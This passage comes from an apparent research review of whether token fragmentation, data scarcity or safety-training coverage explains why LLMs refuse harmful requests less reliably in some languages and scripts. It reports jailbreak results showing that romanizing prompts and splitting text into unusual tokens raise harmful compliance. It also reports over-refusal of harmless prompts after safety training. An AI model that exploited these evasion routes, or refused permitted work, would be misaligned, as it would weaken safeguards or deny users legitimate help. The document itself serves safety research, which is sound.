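|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7% | 74.4% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.9% | 66.8% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| Command A+ | 80.8% | 69.4% | 32.0% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69.0% | 55.9% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.7% | 82.2% | 24.3% | 29.6% |
| TigerLLM | 71.0% | 68.0% | 39.8% | 21.9% |

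Romanization lowered the share of appropriate replies in all six models, but average harmful compliance fell slightly, from 35.8% to 34.0%. Compliance rose by 3 to 9 percentage points in four models and fell in Command A+ and TigerLLM, a Bengali model. Those two probably failed to parse many romanized prompts, since their share of appropriate replies to offensive prompts also fell, from 71.0% to 25.2% and from 75.8% to 32.8% respectively.

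The compliance figures are less reliable than the others. The two judges agreed in 81.9% of cases on whether a reply was appropriate, but in only 48.2% on whether the model had complied. In Bengali script, appropriate and complying replies add up to more than 100% for every model, so some replies must count as both. Replies that gave substantial or direct help were much rarer, at 5% to 22% across models and written forms.

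When Kabir and colleagues asked the models to label the prompts, the models also missed more harm in romanized text. They labeled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts safe in Bengali script and 63.4% when romanized. Mixing in words from other languages raised the rate from 47.0% to only 49.1%. Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether those words were English, Hindi or Urdu, although English words take fewer tokens than Hindi or Urdu words on most tokenizers.

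#### Training on one script

Kabir and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to classify the prompts, which gives the best evidence on safety coverage. They trained one version on Bengali script, one on romanized text and one on all three written forms. The scores below are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that gives each of the four labels equal weight, even the rare ones.

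| Training prompts | Score, Bengali script | Score, romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali script only | 87.2 | 39.4 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 80.2 |
| All three forms | 87.8 | 84.4 |

The tokenizer and the test prompts are the same in every row, so fertility can't explain differences within a column. Changing only the script of the safety examples doubled the score on romanized prompts, and training only on romanized text halved the score on Bengali-script prompts. The classifier does not answer requests, and Kabir and colleagues trained each version only once. But the result makes it plausible that a chat model with refusal examples in only one script would learn to refuse mainly prompts written in that script.

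When the training and test scripts matched, the score was 7 points lower for romanized text than for Bengali script. The gap could come from token fertility, lost spelling distinctions or errors in the romanized prompts, which nobody checked by hand.

### One case worked through

For GPT-4.1 mini, the token ratio can be compared directly with the change in refusals, because Arimbur and colleagues confirm that the model uses GPT-4o's tokenizer, on which the ratio for Bengali is 0.96. *5-Dialects-BN* gives 0.504 tokens per character for GPT-4o mini in Bengali script. At that rate, Kabir and colleagues' prompts, which average 148.7 characters and 23.6 words, have about 3.2 tokens per word. The romanized prompts would have about 3.1 tokens per word at a ratio of 0.96, or 2.5 at the dialect study's ratio of 0.79.

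Under the fragmentation account, romanized prompts should produce slightly fewer unsafe replies. Even if each extra token per word raised the share of inappropriate replies by 10 points, a large effect, a drop from 3.2 to 3.1 tokens per word would lower the share by only about 1 point. Instead, the share rose by 13 points, from 31.0% to 44.1%, and harmful compliance rose by 8.8 points. The predicted direction is wrong with either ratio, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a 13-point change in a sample of 1,037 prompts.

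Poor understanding probably explains little of the rise. GPT-4.1 mini answered offensive prompts appropriately about as often in romanized text (83.8%) as in Bengali script (84.7%), so it seems to have understood most of what it read. Safety coverage is therefore the most likely explanation, although scarce romanized training data could still have weakened the model's recognition of harm.

The contrast was sharper for PolyGuard-Qwen, a safety classifier built on a Qwen model, which missed 32.7% of the unsafe prompts in Bengali script and 60.4% of the romanized ones. If it uses the same tokenizer as Qwen2.5, the romanized prompts had about 37% as many tokens as the Bengali-script ones.

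### Romanized requests to open web pages

Nawal and colleagues romanized the Hindi and Chinese versions of their requests to open harmful web pages, using the formal schemes ITRANS for Hindi and Pinyin for Chinese. The table shows how often four commercial models opened the pages.

| Model | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, romanized | Chinese characters | Chinese, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 67.2% | 23.6% | 81.0% |
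| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 47.0% | 43.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 76.3% | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.9% | 88.5% | 64.2% | 91.5% |
| Average | 43.4% | 69.7% | 43.9% | 74.4% |

Every model opened more pages after romanization. For comparison, their rate in Igbo was 73%. The models therefore respond to romanized Hindi and Chinese much as they do to low-resource languages, even though they were trained on a lot of text in both languages' usual scripts. This fits explanations based on data scarcity and safety coverage. Nawal and colleagues conclude only that the original scripts do not cause the gap between English and other languages. Their data support a stronger claim, because the gap grew after romanization.

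The study did not count tokens. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, which GPT-4.1 probably shares, romanized Hindi takes about 8% more tokens than Devanagari, so the 24-point rise is at least in the direction that fragmentation predicts. An 8% increase seems too small to explain the rise, but ITRANS could easily take more tokens than the Dakshina text because it is an academic scheme that uses capital letters and doubled vowels in ways that few people type. Those spellings would make ITRANS text both more fragmented and rarer in training data, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

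Opening a page also differs from giving harmful help. Nawal and colleagues report no figures for harmful answers to the romanized requests and did not test whether the models understood them. The models identified the goal of about 98% of the requests in Devanagari and 99% of those in Chinese characters. If they did so for far fewer romanized requests, much of the rise could come from models opening pages for requests they did not understand.

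### A result in the opposite direction

*IndicJR* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for 12 South Asian languages, found that romanization lowered jailbreak success in every language. Averaged over 12 models, the drop in success rate ranged from 0.23 in Tamil to 0.43 in Urdu, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper suggests that fragmented romanized text made the attacks less effective.

That explanation requires romanized text to be split into more tokens than native script, which is true for few of the tokenizers that Arimbur and colleagues tested. Romanized Tamil and Urdu take 31% and 48% as many tokens as native script on GPT-4's tokenizer, and at most 11% more on GPT-4o's or Mistral-Nemo's. The paper's exceptions make the explanation even less likely. Jailbreak success against the Sarvam model stayed stable or rose slightly in romanized or mixed Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam. Some Sarvam tokenizers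 split romanized text in these languages more than native text, so fragmentation should have reduced success the most in these cases.

Weaker understanding of romanized text is a better explanation. *IndicJR* requires the model to reply in a fixed JSON format, so an attack probably fails if the model loses track of the instructions. Command A+ and TigerLLM also complied less with romanized prompts, and Atil and colleagues found that complicated jailbreaks work worse in languages a model knows poorly. Romanization could therefore raise compliance with simple requests and lower the success of complicated attacks, even with the same tokenizer.

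### How models process romanized text

Models can understand romanized text better than native script. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory Bengali speech, found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b understood 96% of its romanized items and 79% of the same items in Bengali script. The paper attributes this to a bias in the training data toward web text in Latin letters. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 items, which would make the difference about nine items. The study also found the reverse for individual words. Models recognized one insult in 60% of cases in Bengali script but never in Latin letters, where its spelling is ambiguous.

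*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain et al., 2025) examines how models process native and romanized words internally. It uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, one prompt asks the model to translate the word for "elephant" from Hindi into Italian, and another asks it to translate the word for "sun" from Malayalam into Italian. If copying the activation for "elephant" into the second prompt makes the model answer "elephant", the copied activation carries the concept.

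Saji and colleagues repeated this on Gemma 2 9B with five Indian languages, each written in native script and in Latin letters. The two scripts produced almost the same probabilities for the copied concept, with a KL divergence below 0.01 (identical distributions have a divergence of 0). The model therefore seems to reach nearly the same concept from either script. This suggests that romanization need not prevent a model from understanding a request, so a failure to refuse could arise at a later step, as in the safety-coverage account.

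However, the test used single common words, and each prompt included five example translations. Harmful requests contain longer sentences and rarer words, and they come without examples. *5-Dialects-BN* found a large drop in performance on romanized dialect text, which shows that understanding can suffer on harder material.

The same dialect study has the strongest evidence that fragmentation matters when comparing scripts. It fine-tuned four open models and tested whether the gap between scripts was related to each item's token ratio. The gap grew with the ratio in all four models (p = 0.035 for Gemma and p < 0.001 for the others). But romanized text needs relatively more tokens when its words are rare or oddly spelled, and such words are also harder for other reasons. The regression used results from language tasks and included no data on refusals.

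Saji and colleagues also found that models often produce romanized text internally before they write in another script. They applied the model's final output step to its middle layers, which shows the word the model would write if it stopped there. For six of the seven languages they measured, all except Chinese, fragments of the answer in Latin letters appeared in the last layers before the native script did. When the model translated into romanized text, the answer appeared one or two layers earlier than when it translated into native script.

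They suggest this internal romanization helps the model handle high-fertility languages, but say the idea needs more testing. If it is right, a model partly compensates for fragmentation when it writes, which would make fertility a weaker predictor of behaviour. The idea would explain little about refusals, because a model has to recognize a harmful request while reading it.

### Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin

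All of these comparisons change the token count and the amount of training text together. Serbian makes it possible to keep the token count nearly fixed. People write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and simple rules convert text from one script to the other without losing information or changing its meaning.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the two written forms inside five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The test used 30 sets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Token counts for the same sentence in the two scripts differed by only 1 or 2 on average with the Gemma tokenizer, although the scripts share no word tokens.

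Karne did not test refusals. The study used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many separate features, some of which match recognizable concepts. For each sentence, Karne recorded which of 65,536 features were active at the last token and measured the overlap between two sentences with the Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of active features. For example, if each sentence activates 100 features and they share 70, the similarity is 70/130, or about 0.54.

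| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Original in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. The similarity between scripts rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Differences in token count did not predict this similarity (correlation 0.055, p = 0.19), but they were so small that the test could hardly have found an effect of fertility. The sample is also small, and a harmful request could activate nearly the same features in both scripts and still trigger refusal in only one.

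Karne argues that a model should have seen similar amounts of Serbian in each script because speakers use both about equally often, but the study did not measure the training data. Latin-script Serbian is also very close to Croatian and Bosnian, which add a lot of useful text, while Cyrillic Serbian may benefit from merges learned from Russian. The data volumes for the two scripts are probably closer to equal than those for Devanagari and romanized Hindi, but they may still differ.

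The Serbian pair would suit a clean test of refusals because fertility can vary between models while the meaning stays exactly the same. A researcher would send the same harmful requests in both scripts to several models with different tokenizers, record deflections separately, and fit

$$S_{m,\text{Cyr}} - S_{m,\text{Lat}} = \alpha + \beta\,(F_{m,\text{Cyr}} - F_{m,\text{Lat}}) + \varepsilon_m$$

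where $S$ and $F$ are again attack success rate and fertility. The constant $\alpha$ is the average gap that would remain if both scripts had equal fertility, so it reflects differences in training text and safety examples. The slope $\beta$ is the change in the gap for each extra token per word in Cyrillic. On the Gemma tokenizer the fertility difference is close to zero, so a Gemma model would mainly help to estimate $\alpha$. Estimating $\beta$ requires models whose tokenizers split Cyrillic much more than Latin letters.

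## Changing the tokenizer while holding the language fixed

The Serbian regression needs several models whose tokenizers treat Cyrillic differently, but models from different companies also differ in their data and safety training. A researcher can avoid this problem by training models that differ only in the tokenizer.

### The decisive experiment

The researcher would build two tokenizers, one that splits a language such as Nepali heavily and one that keeps most of its words whole. They would pretrain a model with each tokenizer on the same text, give both models the same safety training, and send both the same harmful requests in Nepali and English. Native speakers would label each reply as refused, harmful or deflected. The effect of the tokenizer on attack success $S$ in Nepali is

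$$E = \left(S_{\text{heavy}}^{\text{Nepali}} - S_{\text{light}}^{\text{Nepali}}\right) - \left(S_{\text{heavy}}^{\text{English}} - S_{\text{light}}^{\text{English}}\right)$$

The second bracket removes differences in general safety, which can arise by chance during training. For example, if the success rates are 40% and 30% in Nepali and 6% and 5% in English, the effect is (40 − 30) − (6 − 5) = 9 points. The fragmentation hypothesis predicts a clearly positive effect, while the data scarcity and safety coverage hypotheses predict almost none.

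Giving both models the same data is hard because developers usually fix the length of training in tokens. A model whose tokenizer splits Nepali into more tokens reaches that limit after reading less text. If both models read the same text instead, that model gets more computation. The experiment therefore needs a third model, so that one comparison holds the number of tokens fixed and another holds the text fixed.

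As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that changes only a model's tokenizer and measures its refusals. Von Rad et al. and Meister et al. changed only the tokenizer, but they measured text prediction. Reusing existing models may take the fewest resources. According to *TokEval*, Altıntaş et al. (2026) have released fourteen models, called TokSuite, that differ only in which existing tokenizer they use. A researcher could give all fourteen the same safety training and compare their refusals by language. The models trained for *TokEval* are also public, but they scored no better than chance on a multilingual reading test, so they would probably deflect most requests.

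### Fertility that more text cannot lower

The two tokenizers can be trained on the same text, because *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* shows that repairing the word-division rule alone cuts Nepali fertility to a third.

The faulty rule, inherited from GPT-2, treats a word as an unbroken run of letters, but Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, classes the vowel signs of Devanagari as marks. The Nepali word for "Nepali" has six characters, three of them vowel signs, and the rule cuts it into six pieces. Since merges happen only inside a piece, the number of tokens $|T(s)|$ for a text $s$ can never be lower than the number of pieces $|P(s)|$:

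$$|T(s)| \ge |P(s)|$$

This gives a lower bound on fertility that can be calculated without training a tokenizer. For Nepali, the bound is 4.67 tokens per word under the letters-only rule and 1.14 under a rule that also accepts marks.

Raising the Nepali share of the tokenizer's corpus from 5% to 95% changed fertility by 1.7% under the letters-only rule and by 33.9% under the repaired rule. The researchers then compared the two rules in five languages, with each language in turn making up half of the corpus.

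| Language | Floor, letters only | Fertility, letters only | Fertility, letters and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 |

The letters-only tokenizers all ended within 2.2% of the floor. The repair raised English fertility by about 2% because whole words in the other language took vocabulary slots that would otherwise have gone to English.

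Repairing the rule so that it accepts marks does not always produce low fertility. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer accepts them but still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which the paper attributes to a lack of Devanagari in its training text. Llama 3's tokenizer, which the paper appears to class as letters-only, needs 3.76, below the 4.67 floor. Its rule probably lets a vowel sign join the letters after it, so the floor applies only to GPT-2's exact rule.

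The letters-only rule affects all 17 of the South and Southeast Asian and similar scripts in the test that write vowels as marks, but not ordinary Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese text. It appears in 63.3% of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In those models, some of the fertility of Hindi or Thai is unrelated to how much text exists. Thai is the most affected, with nine times as many pieces under the rule. Because the sycophancy study classes Thai as high-resource, it would be a good language for testing whether fertility matters when data is plentiful.

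#### How much of the benefit is extra text

The Nepali study also trained three small models of 268 million parameters each, using the three-way design described above. Model C had the letters-only tokenizer and enough extra tokens to cover the same text as model B.

| Model | Word rule | Training tokens | Bits per byte, Nepali | Bits per byte, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Letters only | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 | 1.1706 |
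| B | Letters and marks | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 | 1.1490 |
| C | Letters only | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 | 1.1342 |

When trained on the same number of tokens, model B predicted Nepali 4.4% better than model A. But model A's tokens covered only 63% as much text, and training with its tokenizer on all of the text closed 86% of the gap. Most of the benefit of lower fertility therefore came from fitting more text into the same training budget.

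This adds a route missing from the earlier diagram, in which high fertility reduces the amount of text a model reads. It should matter most for languages with plenty of text, where the budget limits how much the model reads. For a language with little text, a developer may use all of it whatever the tokenizer.

Model C also had 1.59 times as much computation as B, so the comparison favours C. On English, which both rules split in the same way, C did 1.3% better than B. On Nepali it did 0.65% worse, so the heavier splitting may have worsened its Nepali result by about 2%. The researchers trained each model only once, and they acknowledge that a gap of 0.65% is too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. They did not test refusals.

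### Adding Indian-language tokens to an existing model

Adding tokens to an existing model takes much less compute than pretraining several from scratch. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) at Gnani.AI, an Indian company, added 32,000 tokens to the 131,072 of an NVIDIA base model by continuing the merge process on text in eight Indian languages. Average fertility over the eight languages fell from 3.55 to 2.18 tokens per word. It fell most in Gujarati, from 3.61 to 1.91, and least in Hindi, from 2.05 to 1.66.

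The model had not been trained on the new tokens, so each one started with the average of the internal vectors of the old tokens that used to spell it. This still damaged the model's English, lowering accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 79.0% to 71.5%. Training only the new vectors on Indian-language text lowered accuracy to 50.0%, but it returned to 79.0% when 10% of that text was English. A refusal test right after a tokenizer change would therefore measure this kind of damage as well as the effect of fertility.

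Raj and colleagues report safety results only for the finished model, which scored 86.5% on IndicSafe, a set of 5,965 prompts in 12 Indian languages. Its accuracy was 97.9% on the harmless prompts and 85.6% on requests for harmful instructions. They don't report a score for the starting model or for a copy with the old vocabulary, so these figures don't show whether lower fertility improved safety.

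A score for the starting model would not have been enough to isolate the effect of the vocabulary change either. After that change, the model went through about 1.27 trillion tokens of further pretraining, several rounds of fine-tuning on English and Indian-language conversations, and reinforcement learning. The missing control is a second model that kept the old vocabulary and received the same later training.

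The last of these stages shows how far a model's behaviour in a language can change while fertility stays fixed. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers but did not reward answering in the user's language. When asked to extract answers from Indian-language passages, the model replied in English 8.7% of the time before this stage and 91.7% after it. An unreleased version, whose training included a reward for using the requested language, replied in English 15.3% of the time. These figures measure reply language rather than refusals, but refusals also depend on what post-training rewards.

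### What the tokenizer changed in TokEval

*TokEval* has the largest set of controlled tokenizer changes. It covers 44 purpose-built tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of about 128,000, and two existing ones. The purpose-built tokenizers differ in merging algorithm, word-division rule and training text (English only, a balanced multilingual mixture or half code). *TokEval* pretrained a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each tokenizer on identical data.

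The main analysis uses 29 of the tokenizers and 31 languages, and fits

$$D_{T,L} = \beta\, I_{T,L} + u_L + \varepsilon_{T,L}$$

where $D_{T,L}$ is the bits per byte that the model with tokenizer $T$ needs in language $L$, and $I_{T,L}$ is the fertility of that language under that tokenizer, standardized within the language. The term $u_L$ is a baseline for each language, since some languages are harder to predict than others with any tokenizer. The regression proposed earlier for attack success has the same structure, but it would compare models from different developers. Here every model has the same pretraining data, so $\beta$ can't pick up differences in data.

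Fertility had the largest coefficient of the nine tokenizer properties tested. A tokenizer one standard deviation higher in fertility needed 0.018 more bits per byte, roughly 1.5% of a typical score. It is unclear whether this result is statistically significant. The table marks it as highly significant and is described as using clustered standard errors, but according to a footnote, the result is not significant with clustered standard errors. Fertility did not significantly predict accuracy on MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model chooses the grammatical sentence from a pair.

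Lower fertility did not guarantee a better model. One tokenizer used a version of byte-pair encoding designed to even out token counts across languages. It had the most equal counts of all and nearly the lowest average fertility, but its model was among the worst at predicting text in the 31 languages when compared with models whose tokenizers used byte-pair encoding and the same mixture of text. *TokEval* suggests, without testing it, that the extra tokens for rare languages appear so seldom in pretraining that the model barely learns them. If so, a better tokenizer helps only when there is enough text in the language, and lowering fertility alone would do little for the languages with the widest refusal gaps.

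Earlier tokenizer swaps support the same conclusion. *TokEval* cites Rust and colleagues (2021), who replaced a multilingual tokenizer with one built for a single language. This improved results on nearly all tasks, by about as much as a larger share of the pretraining data did. *TokEval* also cites Ali and colleagues (2024), who found that the choice of tokenizer matters but that fertility does not reliably predict which tokenizer will do better. Average fertility may therefore be a poor measure of what makes one tokenizer better than another.

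#### Why the sign reverses on unseen languages

The correlation of −0.57 between fertility and bits per byte across 215 languages comes mostly from the 184 unseen ones. A tokenizer trained on a few languages splits an unseen language into bytes or very short pieces, and the model spreads its predictions over many possible continuations. A tokenizer trained on many languages uses longer pieces learned from other languages, and the model assigns high probability to what follows them in those languages.

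The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, because a piece to which the model gives probability $p$ adds $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the model spreads its probability over many pieces and gives the correct one 1/16, that piece adds 4 bits. If the model is confident in a wrong piece and gives the correct one 1/1,024, the correct piece adds 10 bits.

Two of the tokenizer changes support this explanation. Training the tokenizer on 6 languages instead of 30 lowered bits per byte across the 215 languages by 0.023, and switching to the half-code mixture lowered it by 0.015. Both changes left the tokenizer with fewer pieces for the other languages. However, the correlation weakened to −0.37 and lost significance when fertility was measured on web text instead of parallel translations.

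A model that is cautious about an unseen language does not understand it any better, so there is no reason to expect it to refuse harmful requests in that language more reliably. It would probably deflect them instead. But a jailbreak study that mixes trained and untrained languages could find a misleadingly weak effect of fertility, because the relationship between fertility and jailbreak success may differ between the two groups.

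### Sarvam-M and Gemma 3

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* bases its causal claim about fertility on Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers it describes as built to handle Indian scripts.

The paper's results, combined with the Nepali study's measurements, give the fragmentation account some support. The table shows the fertility of Nepali, one of the paper's 14 low-resource languages. The Gemma figure is for Gemma 2, whose tokenizer may differ from Gemma 3's, and the Sarvam-M figure is for Mistral-Nemo.

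| Model | Tokens per word, Nepali | Sycophancy gap, low-resource minus high-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.13 | 0.8 points |
| Sarvam-M | 3.17 | −1.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 7.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.57 | 16.2 points |

The correlation is 0.95, but it was computed from four models and one language. The two models with the smallest gaps are also the two included because their developers had optimized them for particular non-English languages.

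#### Where Sarvam-M's tokenizer comes from

Sarvam-M does not seem to have a tokenizer built for Indian scripts. Sarvam AI's model card, *sarvam-m*, describes the model as a post-trained version of Mistral-Small. The company's technical blog post, *sarvam m*, divides the work into supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and faster inference, with no step for a new tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues found that Sarvam-M's token counts match Mistral-Nemo's, and *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), which compared 14 tokenizers, describes the two models' tokenizers as structurally identical.

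According to a reseller's page, OpenRouter's *Sarvam-M*, the exact base model is Mistral Small 3.1. Neither tokenizer comparison is with that model, so Sarvam could have replaced the base model's tokenizer with Mistral-Nemo's, though there is no obvious reason to do that. If Sarvam kept the tokenizer, every language has the same fertility in Sarvam-M as in its base, so any improvement over the base can't come from lower fertility but could come from the post-training, which covered English and the main Indian languages.

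Sarvam-M's tokenizer may still split Indian scripts less than the tokenizers of some other models in the study, so low fertility could partly explain its small gap. The study can't show this because it did not test the base model, and the Mistral model it tested has 7 billion parameters, while Sarvam-M has 24 billion. Running the same prompts on Mistral's own chat version of Mistral Small 3.1 would show how much Sarvam's post-training changed the results when fertility is the same.

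Odia would be another useful check. The sycophancy study counts it as a zero-shot language, like Khmer and Lao, but OpenRouter lists it among the languages in Sarvam-M's post-training. If the tokenizer splits Odia about as heavily as Khmer and the model is much less sycophantic in Odia, post-training is the more likely cause of the difference.

#### Gemma 3

A chart in Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* shows lower average fertility for Gemma 3 than for Llama 3.1 or the Mistral Small 3.1 base across English and several Indian languages. But Google chose both the tokenizer and the training data, and no version of Gemma 3 has the same data and a worse tokenizer, so this comparison can't separate their effects. If Sarvam-M uses its base model's tokenizer, Gemma 3 splits Indian languages less than Sarvam-M does. Yet Gemma 3's sycophancy rate in low-resource languages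 was 26.9%, compared with 19.5% for Sarvam-M, which doesn't support a fragmentation effect.

### Splitting the same text differently

Two attack studies measure refusals. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that splitting the same harmful request into different tokens can change whether a model refuses it. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) reports a similar effect for nearly identical texts that a tokenizer splits differently.

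Since the meaning barely changes, these results are good evidence that tokenization can affect refusals, but they don't show that a language with high average fertility is easier to jailbreak. The attacks split text in ways that are unusual for the model, which learned the language and its refusals from text split in the normal way. A Nepali request, even if it becomes many tokens, is split the same way as the Nepali text the model trained on. Attackers also look for cases that work, while fertility is an average over ordinary text.

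A split can be unfamiliar without producing more tokens, so future studies should measure unfamiliarity and token count separately. If unfamiliar splits are the problem, rather than higher token counts, romanized text with irregular spelling should be riskier than a native script that takes more tokens but always splits the same way.

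## What the evidence implies for repairing refusal gaps

When a model refuses less reliably in Nepali than in English, there are several possible repairs. If the cause is fragmentation, a vocabulary that splits Nepali into fewer tokens should help. If the cause is scarce data, more Nepali pretraining text should help, and if it is poor safety coverage, more training examples of refusals in Nepali should help. Translating each request into English before a safety check could work in all three cases. Most trials have tested safety training, which leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so they also show how much of a gap remains when fertility stays the same.

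### Safety training in more languages

In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used latent adversarial training on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model that is now very old. This method changes the model's internal activations to push it towards a harmful answer while training it to refuse anyway. They did this in six languages, ending each round with fine-tuning on ordinary chats to preserve general ability, and kept three more languages for testing. The last column shows their better version, which used English chats in every round.

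| Language | In training | Original model | Adversarial training in English only | Adversarial training in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 4.7% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Spanish | yes | 4.5% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Korean | yes | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Arabic | yes | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Swahili | yes | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Amharic | yes | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mandarin | no | 5.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
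| Greek | no | 5.9% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Vietnamese | no | 5.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

If splitting words into many tokens blocked safety training, English and Spanish should have improved most. Instead, they improved least in proportion, while Greek's jailbreak rate fell almost to zero without any Greek training. However, each rate comes from only 100 replies, so 5.9% is about six replies. We can learn almost nothing from Swahili and Amharic, because both started below 1% and the automated judge, itself built on Llama 2, was inaccurate in both languages.

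Dunca and colleagues report an average reduction of 75% for both of their multilingual versions. Their published rates give 75% for the version with English chats, averaged over all nine languages, but 53% for the version with translated chats. They suspect that poor machine translation degraded the translated chats.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, avoid writing refusals in each language. They translate only the training prompts and add a term to the training objective that makes the model represent all translations of a prompt in the same way. For each prompt, they take the activation at the last token in each language, pass it through a small trained layer, scale it to length 1, and stack the results into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ The added term is

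$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. It is smallest when all the vectors lie along one line. With two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity $c$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$, so with $\tau = 1$ the term falls from 0.51 at $c = 0.4$ to 0.30 at $c = 0.9$.

Bu and colleagues tested ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish, and report that safety in all of them rose to about the English level. The method compares activations after the model has read the whole prompt, so it can only work if the model has recovered enough of the meaning from the token fragments by then.

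#### Results by language and script

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) report the most detailed results in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They started with harmful English prompts and replaced the words that make each one harmful with labelled blanks. A model that would refuse to translate the full request will translate this template, and it then fills the blanks in the target language. Filling them with harmless words instead gives a matching benign prompt. They fine-tuned existing models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, then trained them to prefer the better of their own replies. They tested the models on prompts from a different benchmark, HarmBench, in 60 languages, 16 of which were absent from training.

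The table averages their published attack success rates by script. It leaves out English, and also Serbian, which has two scripts.

| Model | 39 Latin-script languages, before | After | 19 languages in other scripts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.1% | 1.5% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 20.7% | 2.3% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.7% | 2.0% | 18.3% | 2.0% |

In Llama, languages in non-Latin scripts started 3.5 points worse than those in Latin script and ended level with them. The gap to English also shrank, from 6.0 points to 1.8 in Llama and from 20.2 to 2.6 in Olmo. Script tracks token fertility only roughly, but closely enough that a strong fragmentation effect should have left a visible difference between scripts.

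Training also helped languages it did not include. Llama's average fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in the 16 held-out languages and from 16.0% to 2.0% in the others. In Apertus, the two worst results after training were Zulu (12.4% to 9.7%) and Hausa (11.1% to 6.9%), both held out and written in Latin letters. Armenian and Georgian, also held out but with their own scripts, ended at 1.1% and 1.3%. Scarce text explains this pattern better than fragmentation does.

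Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, found a similar split on Qwen3-8B. As a baseline for their method, they fine-tuned the model on refusals in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested it on MultiJail.

| Language | Script | In training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Bengali | yes | 22.2% | 8.9% |
| Korean | Hangul | no | 13.3% | 5.7% |
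| Thai | Thai | no | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Javanese | Latin | no | 19.7% | 35.9% |
| Swahili | Latin | no | 94.9% | 96.2% |

Six kinds of preference training also left the share of Swahili replies judged harmful between 94% and 96%. That is suspiciously high, since Atil and colleagues found 17% for Swahili on the older Qwen2.5 7B, though with different prompts. The judge may have counted confused replies as harmful. But both languages in which the training failed to repair refusals use Latin letters.

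Some published safety gains do not appear on a second test. *MPO* (2025) trains a model to transfer its preference for safe replies from its strongest language to the others, and reports better multilingual safety than earlier methods. But when Neuwinger and colleagues ran the released Llama model on MultiJail, its average rate outside English was 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the untrained version. A Llama model trained on RefusEU, a set of refusals in 12 European languages described in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), scored 0.0% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese combined. A model that refuses everything would also score zero, so the RefusEU model should be tested on harmless prompts too.

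#### What it costs

Safety training can make a model worse at other things. In the trial by Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and Apertus's from 63.3% to 51.4%. After training, Olmo refused 19.8% of non-English prompts labeled harmless, up from 2.7%, although Llama's rate barely changed and Apertus's fell. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels.

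The attack success rates depend on an automated judge and do not separate deflections from refusals. Two other judges also found that Apertus and Llama improved on a sample of 5,000 replies, though they often disagreed with the first judge about individual replies.

### The claim that the tokenizer caps safety

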